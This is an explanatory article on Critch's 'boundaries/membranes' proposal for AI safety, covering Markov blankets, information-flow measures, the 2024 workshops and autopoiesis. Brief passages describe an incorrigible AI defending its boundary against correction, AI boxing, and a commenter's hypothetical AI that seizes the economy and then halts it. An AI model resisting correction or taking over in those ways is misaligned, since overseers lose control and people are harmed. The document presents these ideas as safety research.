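# Agent boundaries, membranes and Markov blankets as safety concepts

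## What boundary respect means and where the proposal came from

In AI safety research, a boundary is the physical or informational layer that separates a living system from its surroundings and through which the two affect each other. The researcher Andrew Critch gave the word this sense in a 2022 series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked web forums where much early-stage AI safety work appears. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) gives as examples a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, an office network's firewall, a national border and the long-standing separation of two social groups. Each boundary separates an interior (a cell's chemistry, a household's life) from an environment (everything else) and controls most of what passes between them.

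Some researchers think AI developers could use this idea to avoid one of the hardest problems in their field. Developers usually aim for an AI that wants what people want, but nobody has managed to write down what people want or found a sure way to check that a machine has learned it. The boundary proposal is less demanding, since an AI that leaves people's bodies, minds, homes and countries intact might be safe even if it had never learned human values. The independent researcher Chris Lakin (2023) gives the example of a bacterium in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*. Respecting a bacterium's boundary roughly means not disrupting its membrane, and a machine could do that without any theory of what bacteria prefer.

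Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, argues that boundaries are easier to specify than values because preferences can be observed only indirectly, through behaviour, while several observers can measure the same boundary by how much information passes between two sets of variables. He therefore treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and avoids describing a boundary as something that humans merely prefer an AI to respect. Most of the later dispute concerns this claim. If a boundary turns out to depend on who is observing it, or on what the people inside it want, the proposal loses much of its advantage over teaching an AI human values.

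Critch also distinguished boundaries from social norms, though he thought the two were related. Suppose Alex wants to hug his boss in a culture that frowns on touching people without their consent. The norm protects a space around the boss and includes a procedure for entering it, which is to ask. If the boss says yes, Alex crosses the boundary without violating it. A violation, in the sense that matters for safety, is a crossing that the system's own decision process did not allow. The distinction between crossing and violation matters because an AI that never crossed any boundary could not vaccinate anyone.

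### Three tools from probability theory

The mathematics of boundaries is based on Bayesian networks, Markov blankets and mutual information, all standard concepts that predate the safety proposal.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to any other that it directly influences. Each quantity has a table of probabilities. The usual teaching example is a house alarm that a burglary or an earthquake can set off. Two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone the owner when they hear it. In the version that Georgetown University reproduces for its students, a burglary has a probability of 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm goes off 95% of the time if both happen, 94% for a burglary alone, 29% for an earthquake alone and 0.1% if neither happens. John calls 90% of the time when the alarm sounds and 5% of the time when it does not. For Mary the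 figures are 70% and 1%.

The missing arrows do most of the work. John hears the alarm but has no other connection with the burglar, so no arrow runs from "burglary" to "John calls". As lecturers at Oregon State University write it, the probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product of small pieces:

P(John, Mary, alarm, burglary, earthquake) = P(John | alarm) × P(Mary | alarm) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake) × P(burglary) × P(earthquake)

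The vertical bar means "given". Five yes-or-no quantities would need 31 separate numbers if anything could depend on anything, and this network needs ten.

The saving comes from conditional independence. Two quantities X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if Y adds no information about X once Z is known; in symbols, P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z). An owner who gets a call from John and knows nothing else should raise the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to about 1.6%. An owner who already knows that the alarm is sounding should put it at about 37%, and John's call doesn't change that, because he is only reporting the alarm.

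In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term Markov blanket for a set of variables that screens off a given variable from all the others in this way. In a Bayesian network, a variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into) and its children's other parents together form a Markov blanket. In the alarm network, "burglary" has no parents. Its one child is "alarm", whose other parent is "earthquake", so its blanket is "alarm" and "earthquake". Once the owner knows both of these, neither neighbour can tell the owner anything more about whether there was a burglary.

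The earthquake belongs in the burglary's Markov blanket along with the alarm, even though burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated. The Stanford CS221 course notes warn against treating the earthquake as irrelevant for that reason. The two causes are independent until somebody observes their common effect, and then evidence about one is evidence about the other. When the alarm is sounding, the probability of a burglary is about 37%. It drops to about 0.3% if the owner then feels the ground shake, because the earthquake accounts for the noise, and rises to about 48% if the owner instead learns that there was no earthquake.

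A Markov blanket in Pearl's sense describes which pieces of knowledge make others redundant within a given model. The earthquake in this example does not physically enclose the burglary, so treating a blanket as a membrane in the world requires a further argument. The alarm is closer to what Critch wants. On its own, it is a blanket between the two telephone calls and the burglary and earthquake, because whatever happens to the house reaches the neighbours only through the alarm. A living system's boundary is meant to work like this in both directions and to keep doing so over time, and Critch's formal definition adds both features.

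Real boundaries leak, though, and a Markov blanket either screens off completely or fails to be one. Mutual information supplies the missing scale. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces one's uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss holds one bit of uncertainty. Suppose a device copies the result but gets it wrong 10% of the time, like the noisy disk drive with which MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, introduces the subject. Somebody who sees the copy is still a little unsure of the original, and the standard formula puts the remaining uncertainty at

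−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The copy therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Nearly half the information is lost, even though nine copies in ten are right, because the reader cannot tell which ones are wrong. At an error rate of 50%, the copy would still match the original half the time but would carry no information.

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables when a third is already known. It is zero exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent given the third, as John's call and the burglary are given the alarm. Researchers can therefore use it to measure how much a boundary leaks. If the interior and the environment share no information beyond what the layer between them accounts for, the layer is a perfect blanket. If they share a few bits beyond that, it is slightly leaky.

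### Critch's four posts

Critch announced the plan for his *«Boundaries» Sequence* on 26 July 2022 (Critch, 2022). He planned to start with an idea missing from game theory, then discuss some problems he saw in effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible), gaps in AI alignment, and finally the risk of human extinction. He wrote «boundaries» in angled quotation marks to mark the technical sense.

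The opening post, published the same day, dealt with game theory. Critch objected that the theory's models of rational agents lack any notion of a protected inside, which he thought could help settle what each party falls back on when a negotiation fails. He already connected the idea with AI in this post, writing that whether AI causes human extinction depends on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind and those around territories and cyberspace.

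Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that plenty of people had noticed the importance of boundaries before. He pointed to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things using Markov blankets, and to autopoiesis, the study of systems that produce and maintain themselves. Critch agreed with the references and narrowed his claim, replying that the idea was missing from economics and game theory and that he had never meant nobody had thought of it. That seems right, and the new part of the proposal was its use of boundaries in bargaining and AI safety.

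Part 2 followed on 6 August and had almost no mathematics. In it, Critch traced eight habits of effective altruists and of the overlapping "rationalist" community around LessWrong to the way they handled boundaries. Some people, he argued, had worked themselves into exhaustion because they had dissolved the line between their jobs and their lives, and others mixed romance with work. He was also uneasy about the "pivotal act", a plan in which one actor makes the world safe by a single drastic move, because it would violate the boundaries of a great many institutions. Effective altruists choose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Critch suggested replacing tractability with "approachability", because one might simply treat an illness but has to approach a social system, which has boundaries. One reader asked where the membrane was in work-life balance, and thought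 Critch had conflated a preference about how others behave with a physical or informational layer.

In Part 3a, published on 30 October, Critch defined a boundary mathematically as an approximate Markov blanket with a direction, so that inward and outward influence count separately. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who had built his own formalism for dividing a world into an agent and its environment, called the post his favourite LessWrong reading of the past year and listed several things in the model that he would change.

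Part 3b, on 14 December, applied the idea to eight known alignment problems that Critch had earlier asked his readers to vote on. For example, a corrigible AI is one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. In Critch's terms, such an AI opens its own boundary so that humans can change how it works, and respects theirs by not interfering with the perceptions and thoughts they use to decide whether a correction is needed. By contrast, an incorrigible AI defends its own boundary too strongly. This is a redescription, as Critch more or less admitted when he said that his main goal was to convey the concept, and it leaves open when the AI should open its boundary and to whom. But it describes in the same terms two duties that people usually discuss separately, accepting correction and not manipulating the people who make it.

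Critch had planned a post on extinction risk as the last step, but it does not appear in the forum's index of writing on the subject, which Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, set up. He returned to boundaries in March 2023, in an essay on norms that distant civilisations might share. There he gave his shortest definition of a boundary, "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in some abstract space such as cyberspace.

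### Dalrymple, Lakin and the change of name

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, did the most to turn the concept into a safety plan. He took it up within weeks of Critch's first post. In August 2022 he suggested on Twitter that the world might eventually need a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees its citizens a basic level of security and does nothing else. He proposed to score it by how far anyone's «boundaries» were violated and how far anyone fell short of basic natural resources. On 20 December, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he made boundaries part of a larger design in which software would check an AI's plans against a formal safety requirement before anyone carried them out. He credited Critch and Garrabrant with the progress that made him optimistic about writing such a requirement. A month later he said his current favourite goal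 for AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He thought it far less ambitious than "human values", and far less "anti-natural or buck-passing" than corrigibility.

An AI can respect the boundaries of people's bodies and homes by doing nothing, but to defend those boundaries it has to act against whoever threatens them, perhaps by force. Supporters have not always distinguished the two, though Lakin did. In *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (May 2023), Lakin summarised Dalrymple's hope that boundaries could serve as a minimal morality for the first very capable systems, and added that he disagreed with telling an AI to minimise violations. Dalrymple endorsed the summary as a fair picture of his best hope at the time.

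Lakin, who had a background in physics and in running events, created the forum's tag for the topic in April 2023. On 3 May he published *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023), a survey of everything he could find that linked boundaries with AI safety. He described interest as having grown substantially within a year. Besides Critch, Dalrymple and Garrabrant, he listed John Wentworth, who studies how agents form and counted boundaries among his open problems, and Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies. Miller works on the "object-capability" model from computer security, which gives each process access only to the resources it needs. Some of the others in the survey hoped to discover boundaries that already exist, but Miller didn't need Markov blankets to find them, because in his model a programmer draws the boundary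 and cryptography can enforce it.

The proposal also drew early criticism. One commenter accepted that Markov blankets could capture boundaries but doubted that any finite list of prohibitions would keep humanity safe. His example was an AI that, without entering anyone's body or home, takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops the machines.

Later that month the term changed to a compromise, "«boundaries/membranes»". *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone*, a post in Lakin's series, explains that people kept misunderstanding "boundaries" in conversation because the word has other everyday meanings, some of which conflict with the technical one. Setting a boundary with a colleague means announcing a preference, whereas a cell has a boundary without announcing anything. Critch had considered "membranes" for his title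 in 2022 but kept "boundaries" because it suggested social norms, the same association that later confused people. Lakin went back to "Boundaries" when naming the workshops he organised.

### The workshops of 2024

Lakin and Evan Miyazono organised the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, held in Austin, Texas, on 10–12 February 2024. Miyazono, an applied physicist by training, had just founded Atlas Computing to work on Dalrymple's architecture. In November 2023 the organisers invited applications from people who knew about formal computer security, Friston's theory, or the junctions through which neighbouring cells exchange signals. They wanted a list of promising research directions and of experiments that could start soon. They also published some questions they could not answer, including what a "boundary protocol" (a formal account of allowable exceptions to the ban on violations) would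 look like, and whether Critch's definition could avoid depending on physical time. Thirteen people came, including Critch, Garrabrant, Dalrymple and Abram Demski. Demski had recently published a post titled *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, with a bracketed concession that they might be if the blankets were non-causal.

The Foresight Institute, the donor Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, paid for the meeting in Austin on 10 February 2024. Lakin (2023) also proposed a further fund to pair "chefs", who had thought a lot about boundaries, with "cooks", who had time to carry out a project. He asked for $40,000, enough to pay four cooks for a month. The Long-Term Future Fund had given $5,000, and on 9 February 2024 Lakin reported a $40,000 grant from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. A private donor supported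 Lakin's own research. Lakin sought up to $93,392 for the next workshop, which Dalrymple had asked him to plan, and expected to need about $75,000. By then Dalrymple was running a much larger programme at ARIA, the British government's research agency. In an April 2024 update, Lakin gave its budget as more than $74 million over four years. That programme replaced the Open Agency Architecture and covers safeguarded AI in general.

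The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop took place in Berkeley in April 2024. Its organisers wanted participants to go beyond exploring, make design decisions and arrive at a model definite enough to be useful. They invited more mathematicians, many of them specialists in category theory, an abstract language for describing how structures fit together. Few people attended both meetings, fewer than the organisers had intended, and Dalrymple could not come. Manuel Baltieri and Brendan Fong ended up guiding the discussion.

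On the second morning, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, the study of how one system keeps another in a desired state. It interested the participants so much that they dropped their plan and agreed to spend the remaining time on the topics he had raised. His subject was the good regulator theorem, which is roughly that whatever controls a system well must in some sense be a model of it. One group went through the talk word by word, looking for a formal counterpart for each term. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), which came out of this session, recommends double categorical systems theory as the natural language for boundaries. Another group tried to generalise the law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance to counter.

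The workshop produced a handful of informal write-ups and a change of direction, but not the agreed model of a boundary that the organisers had hoped for. Miyazono still saw concrete problems worth funding, such as whether a violation specified in one scientific model could be reliably identified in another, an ability that an AI reasoning with many models at once would need. But he also saw that work on such problems could drift a long way from Critch's formulation. A follow-up was harder to arrange because about 40% of the participants normally went to conferences on applied category theory, another 40% to conferences on artificial life, and the rest to neither. He also suggested keeping "membrane" for the layer that marks off a body and finding another word, perhaps "margins", for the range of conditions in which an agent can live. Critics of the agenda have often had the confusion between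 these two meanings in mind too.

### Since the workshops

Work on the agenda under its own name has almost stopped. Lakin, who posts as Chipmonk, keeps a list of his best posts on the topic, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, and its newest entry is a short piece on autonomy from October 2024. As of August 2026, the forum's boundaries tag had only one post from the previous twenty months, Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* of 22 December 2025, which had no comments. But Virgo and the mathematician Martin Biehl took some of the Berkeley questions to a panel at a later workshop in Kyoto, and Baltieri, Fong and Miyazono discussed a continuation.

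Forum tags can miss relevant work, because someone has to attach them and a category theorist working on open systems has no reason to. Zarncke's title points to one area where the work could continue without the name. Every version of the proposal needs a way to find the agents before anyone can protect them, and Critch's definition applies only once someone has divided the world into an inside and an outside.

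## Critch's definition: a boundary as a limit on information flow

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system as (a) a part of the world in which (b) one subsystem, the boundary, approximately separates another, the interior, from everything else. In addition, (c) some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward, and (d) the boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep all four clauses true. The first three clauses lead to a formula that can be computed in small cases, but the fourth, which is needed to distinguish a living thing from a sealed box, has much less mathematical support.

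### The world in four parts

Critch represents the whole world as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state in steps, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Each state describes everything that exists at one moment, including the living system. A starting point and a table of transition probabilities determine how likely every possible history is. Critch writes φ for a probability distribution over whole histories.

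Critch knows that his model leaves out relativity, because it uses a single sequence of moments, and quantum mechanics, because it uses ordinary probabilities rather than the more basic wave amplitudes. He thinks the concept of a boundary still works despite both omissions.

He then splits each state into an interior V (his "viscera"), a boundary B and an environment E, and splits B into an active part A and a passive part P. A contains the boundary features that the interior mainly controls, and P contains those that the environment mainly controls. One can read A as the system's actions and P as its perceptions. For a person looking at a lamp, the direction of the eyes belongs to A and the light on the retina to P. Every state of the world must correspond to exactly one combination of V, A, P and E, so that the split omits nothing and counts nothing twice. The parts need not be separate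 regions of space.

Four components at one moment could influence four components at the next in sixteen ways. A perfect boundary rules out four of them:

- E does not directly affect the next V or the next A.
- V does not directly affect the next E or the next P.

The environment can still change the interior, but its influence takes at least two steps, first to P and then to V. Influence in the other direction goes from V to A and then to E.

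Other researchers had already divided a blanket into sensory and active variables. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) credit the idea to the literature on Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. Critch found Friston's writing hard to follow and built his version from scratch with Bayesian networks. After his second draft, he found almost the same diagram in a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote, and the similarity encouraged him.

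### Infiltration and exfiltration

Since real boundaries leak, Critch measures how far the missing arrows are really missing. Writing I(X; Y | Z) for the mutual information of X and Y when Z is already known, he defines

Infiltration = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Agg over t of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

"Agg" stands for any way of combining the figures for successive moments into one, such as an average or a maximum. Infiltration is the number of bits that observing the environment would add to a forecast of the system's interior and actions one step later, for an observer who already knows everything about the current state of the system and its boundary. Exfiltration is the number of bits that observing the interior would add to a forecast of the surroundings one step later, for an observer who already knows the current state of the surroundings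 and the boundary.

The observer has to know the present V because living things have memories. A woman who read a headline yesterday shares information with the newspapers that printed it, even though she is not looking at one now. A simpler test, which checks whether the interior and environment are independent given the present boundary, would count that shared information as a leak. Infiltration excludes it because the headline is already part of her present interior. Partly for such reasons, the name "directed Markov blanket" is loose. A comment under *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* points out that an approximate information boundary is not strictly a Markov blanket.

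A small example shows how the measure behaves. Let E and P be independent fair coin tosses, and ignore A. At the next step V copies P, as it should, except that with probability q it copies E directly. Write h(x) for the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability x:

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

An observer who knows P but not E can be wrong about the next V only if the interior copies E and E happens to differ from P. That has probability q/2, so the observer's uncertainty is h(q/2). Now let the observer see E as well. Half the time E equals P and the next V is certain. The other half of the time the two differ, and the uncertainty is h(q). The average is h(q)/2, so

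Infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

This is 0 bits at q = 0, about 0.05 at q = 0.1, about 0.31 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1. For small q it is close to q/2. The same calculation gives the exfiltration of a system whose surroundings should copy A but copy V instead with probability q.

Whether "Agg" is an average or a maximum can make a large difference. Suppose a boundary is perfect except at one step in a thousand, when the interior copies the environment. Its average infiltration is 0.001 bits and its maximum is 1 bit. For a cell whose membrane bursts once, the maximum is surely the better measure. Critch allows either, and he sets no threshold above which a boundary no longer counts as a boundary.

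Infiltration closely resembles transfer entropy, a standard measure of how many bits one process's past adds to a forecast of another, beyond what the second process's own past provides. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy does not measure flow, and their argument covers every quantity built on conditional mutual information. In their main example, X is a series of coin tosses, and the next Y is 1 if the present X and Y differ and 0 if they match. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, but neither X alone nor Y's own past alone helps predict Y, so the bit comes from the two together. They explain that, in general, conditioning on a second source adds information that the two sources supply only together and removes information that either could supply alone.

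The added part does little harm to Critch's purpose. If the next V depends on whether P and E match, the environment is reaching the interior without going through P, and only how much of the influence to attribute to E is in doubt. The removed part is a more serious problem. If P always equals E in the coin example, as it would for a creature with accurate senses, infiltration is zero for every q, even at q = 1, when the interior takes everything directly from the environment. The direct channel exists but adds no information beyond what P provides, so the measure would detect it only when the senses and the environment disagreed.

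Something similar happens if E never varies. A gas that has always filled the room and always seeps through the skin contributes zero bits, because nobody was uncertain about it. Infiltration depends on φ, the range of histories that somebody treats as possible, and Critch does not say which φ to use. His verbal definition is about causes but his measure is statistical, so in both cases it misses a direct channel that someone could find by deliberately changing E.

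### The decision rule and the circular clause

For clause (d), Critch introduces a decision rule, r, which takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The world's true transition probabilities also depend on E, so a decision rule describes the system without any direct effect of the environment. Critch specifies only the rule's inputs and outputs, so it could be a neural network, or a procedure that updates beliefs and then picks a good enough action.

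He then needs a description error, a number for how badly r predicts what the system does. He requires only that the error be zero exactly when r matches the true probabilities. One of his suggestions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with r instead of the true probabilities. If the error is zero at every step, infiltration must be zero too. E is not an input to r, so if r gives the true probabilities, they are the same whatever E is. Knowing E then adds nothing to the forecast, which is what zero infiltration means.

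The converse fails, since a system with a perfect boundary can still have a bad description. But when error is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, infiltration and error are more tightly connected than Critch spells out. Conditional mutual information is itself an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) presents transfer entropy in this form. At each step, the error of any decision rule therefore equals the infiltration plus a penalty for not being the best available rule. In the coin example with q = 0.1, the best rule is "copy P 95% of the time", and its error is 0.05 bits, all of it infiltration. The rule "copy P 99% of the time" has an error of about 0.11 bits.

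A system can have a low error and still decide badly. For example, a simple rule may perfectly predict the flight of a moth that circles a lamp until it dies.

Critch adds up the description error over a stretch of time and calls r a good fit if the total is small. This requires infiltration to stay low during that time and the system's own behaviour not to ruin the description later. If a bacterium swims into acid, its membrane dissolves, and soon there is no interior or boundary left for the rule to describe. A rule can keep fitting only if a system that follows it stays in a condition where the rule still fits. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular and compares it to a fixed point in mathematics, a value that an operation returns unchanged. He accepts the circularity because systems that act in ways that keep them going are the ones that still exist, which is a basic form of natural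 selection.

Critch differs here from Friston's school, which treats a living system as minimising surprise. He thinks that many organisms accept results that are good enough, and that a theory treating them as minimisers leaves out bargains in which they save energy for other ends. He also thinks organisms exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision makers, which is not the same as avoiding surprise.

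The environment's counterpart to the decision rule is the situation rule, which predicts the next P and E from the present A, P and E. It works perfectly when exfiltration is zero. A living system needs both rules to survive. For the situation rule to keep working, the environment must also be hospitable enough not to destroy the arrangement, and Critch suggests this as a definition of the system's niche.

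Clause (d) matters a lot for safety, because infiltration alone misses most ordinary harm. A swallowed poison or a convincing lie comes in through the passive boundary and adds nothing to infiltration. The harm from the poison shows up only afterwards, when the rule that described the victim no longer applies, and the harm from the lie may not show up at all. Critch counts a crossing as harmless if the system's own decision rule keeps operating and allows it, as when two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, but he gives no formula for that condition.

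### Counting bits and reading preferences

Critch's claim that boundaries are more basic than preferences rests on this arithmetic. In Part 3a he still describes the preservation of boundaries as a special kind of preference with a relatively objective meaning that different parties can verify. In the next post he goes further by applying the claim to AI boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through chosen output channels. He would define the box by information flow, so that engineers could check its walls without first working out what anybody wants or whether the AI cares about it. Some people had argued that a well-aligned AI would need no box, because it would stay where its makers preferred it to stay.

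One reader replied that preferences are also part of the world and can be in plain view, as in a program whose source code anyone can read. The reader granted that human preferences are usually hidden, and that a hidden preference probably lies inside a boundary that is easier to detect. On this view, the difference between detecting boundaries and detecting preferences is practical rather than one of principle.

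Even the convenience of counting bits depends on the system. Infiltration concerns the next V given the present V, so computing it requires data on the interior. Biologists need very little data for a cell, because certain dyes enter only when the membrane has broken. Nobody has an equally simple test for a human mind, and an outsider with a detailed enough record of a person's brain to count the bits might well be able to read the person's preferences from the same record. The bit-counting argument is therefore stronger for bacteria than for people, who are the main concern of AI safety. Outsiders would also need to agree on where V ends and E begins before they could compare figures.

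### Garrabrant's objections

Critch describes his formalism as something like Garrabrant's Cartesian frame extended over time. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a frame as a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome for each pair of act and state. In their example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. The seaside road is worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is worth 5 in any weather. Cartesian frames are good for comparing tables of values like this one, for instance before and after she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, and for treating a sales department as an agent within a larger agent, the company.

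The agent in a frame is separate from the environment by definition, so the weather cannot influence the driver's choice. Critch divides Garrabrant's agent into an interior and a boundary, adds time, and allows the separation to be incomplete to varying degrees. Garrabrant thought that treating inward and outward influence separately improved on his own view, in which the boundary screened off the two sides symmetrically. He also had objections to the model and suggested changes, though he often did not know how to make them.

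Garrabrant first doubted the split of the boundary into A and P, because some features seem to belong to both sides or to neither. He would rather define the active part as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing out of the interior, define the passive part as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing in from the environment, and let the two overlap. Critch answered that his definition already allows an active feature to be a bit passive. He proposed sorting the features with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, so that each feature would go to whichever of V and E controls more of it. Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an old draft, but he still found a clean division of B into A and P unrealistic and was not convinced that the two categories are natural.

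Shapley values sometimes fail to assign a feature to either V or E. Suppose a feature is 1 when a bit of V and a bit of E differ, and control is measured by how many bits of the feature each explains. Neither explains anything alone, but together they explain everything, so each gets exactly half the credit. The pressure on a hand during a handshake is probably such a case, or close to one.

Garrabrant also objected to Critch's treatment of time, in which a system persists along a single timeline. He thinks that time and boundaries both come down to which facts screen off which others, so a theory of boundaries shouldn't assume a simple picture of time. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, written a month earlier and based on a draft of Critch's post, he suggested that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary. He admitted that his objection was hard to act on, and that saying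 something interesting with a simple notion of time was better than saying nothing.

The length of a time step also affects how much infiltration the definition counts, though Critch thought it was a detail he could add later. Suppose each step lasts a second, and within one step a lamp comes on, light reaches the retina, and the brain registers it. The passive boundary at the start of the second contained no information about the lamp, so the change in V counts as infiltration even though the light came in the normal way, through the eyes. With steps of a millisecond, the same event contributes almost nothing. Another reader noticed the opposite inconvenience, that an exchange between agents can take too many steps. A message between two of Critch's agents takes at least three steps to go out and produce a reply (from A of the first to P of the second, then to the second's A, then to the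 first's P), whereas in the usual models both agents act and then both observe in a single step.

Garrabrant's remaining complaint was about physical nodes. He wanted interiors and boundaries to be features of the world rather than collections of things in it. One can pick out an agent by listing its atoms or by splitting the set of possible states of the world into independent factors, one of which describes the agent. The second method is more general, since any list of atoms gives such a factoring but many factorings correspond to no list of atoms. Genes, memes and algorithms have no definite set of atoms, and Garrabrant expected such informational organisms to become more powerful relative to physical ones.

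Critch agreed with the distinction and wanted the word "boundary" to cover both senses, because social boundaries are seldom easy to describe in terms of particles. He proposed "boundary part" for a piece of physical space and "boundary factor" for a factor of the state space, and Garrabrant accepted. The published definition splits states into V, A, P and E and does not require the pieces to be places, so the two men were closer on this point than the exchange first suggests. Garrabrant also said that finite factored sets, his newer theory of such factorings, could not yet express the direction of information flow, and that he saw why Critch had drawn nodes and arrows.

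### What the definition leaves open

The most important gap for safety is that the formulas can test a proposed boundary but cannot choose one. Infiltration and exfiltration are both zero if V contains the whole world and E contains nothing, or if everything is environment. The definition needs a further condition to exclude these trivial solutions and to favour the skin over an arbitrary surface a metre outside it. The split is also fixed over time, and people have since disputed at length whether a blanket can follow an agent that moves. A reader raised the related problem that a baby grows inside its mother and acquires its boundaries over years, while a dying person loses them gradually, and it is not obvious how the definition applies during these changes.

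Nobody has access to the variables either. V, A, P and E together describe everything, and Critch left for later the compressed versions that an organism or an observer could hold in mind. His next post sketches one. An organism carries a simplified model of the world, and the model is useful if running it forward gives roughly the same result as letting the world run and then simplifying the outcome. On this account, an AI that made people's simplified models stop working would be committing a kind of boundary violation. Critch did not say how to measure such a violation.

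Clause (d) is also too easy to satisfy. A granite pebble satisfies it if we call its core the interior and its outer millimetre the boundary. Heat and pressure reach the core through the outer layer, so infiltration is small if the time steps are short. The rule "stay as you are, and warm up when the surface does" will predict the pebble for centuries, and following it doesn't destroy the pebble. Critch's words exclude the pebble because it makes no decisions, but a decision rule in his mathematics is any function with the right inputs and outputs, and this rule qualifies. The pebble is therefore better at surviving than any bacterium, according to the formulas. The difference must lie in something the bacterium has to do to maintain its membrane that the pebble does not.

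## The case from biology: living things that make their own boundaries

Unlike a pebble, a bacterium has to make its own boundary, a membrane. The membrane's molecules wear out, and the bacterium's chemistry replaces them using food from outside. That chemistry works only because the membrane keeps its ingredients together, so if either fails, the other soon fails too. This circular dependence is the best biological reason to think that some boundaries mark real units, because the cell's own activity separates inside from outside, whether or not anyone is observing it.

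Around 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this arrangement autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". In Varela's formal definition, reproduced in Whitaker's *Introductory Tutorial* (1996), an autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products (1) keep regenerating the network that made them and (2) mark it off as a distinct unit in space. A car factory doesn't meet the first condition, because it makes cars and not factories. An explosion doesn't meet the second, because its reactions trigger one another but never form a boundary around themselves.

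In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana and Varela also distinguish a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the parts that stand in those relations. A cell can replace every molecule and keep its organisation, and a change destroys it only if that organisation ends. A swallowed poison does harm by this test, although it does not increase infiltration as Critch defines it.

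### A ring of particles and a glider

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, built a computer model to show how little chemistry the idea needs. Particles move about on a square grid. Most are substrate, the raw material, and one is a catalyst. The model has three rules:

- Two substrate particles that meet the catalyst fuse into a "link".
- Links that meet can bond, with at most two bonds each, and so form chains.
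- Any link may spontaneously fall apart into two substrate particles.

Battle reran the model in *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata*, using code based closely on Varela's algorithm. In one run, the first link appeared at step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. At step 8, two neighbouring links could not bond because the program allows only wide angles between bonds. One of them disintegrated at step 16, the remaining links formed new bonds, and the chain closed around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring but links cannot, so spare links collect inside, where they can fill a gap.

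Battle then built a version without a grid, in which particles collide in continuous space. Occasionally a chain closes with no catalyst inside. Battle calls these rings zombies because they have nothing to supply new links and decay without repair. For a while, a zombie ring separates an inside from an outside as well as a living one does, but like a pebble and unlike a bacterium, it does not maintain its own boundary.

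The model is less self-sufficient than it looks. In 1997, Barry McMullin and Varela re-examined the original program and found a rule that the 1974 paper had left out. The rule stops loose links near the ring from bonding with one another, which keeps them free for repairs. The programmer also supplies the catalyst. Nothing in the system makes it and it never decays, so the network does not meet the definition's requirement that it regenerate all of itself.

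The cognitive scientist Randall Beer chose an even simpler case, the Game of Life, in which he could check everything. It is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours turns or stays on, a cell with two keeps its state, and any other cell turns or stays off. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that recurs every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer counts the "off" cells around the five as part of the glider, because the pattern cannot continue unless they are off, and treats them as a kind of boundary.

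Twenty-four further cells surround the glider, with 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible combinations of on and off. Beer tried every combination on each of the glider's two basic shapes. The combinations destroyed one shape in 99.57% of cases and the other in 99.87%. In the remaining cases, roughly 72,000 and 22,000 respectively, the glider carried on, sometimes in a new direction.

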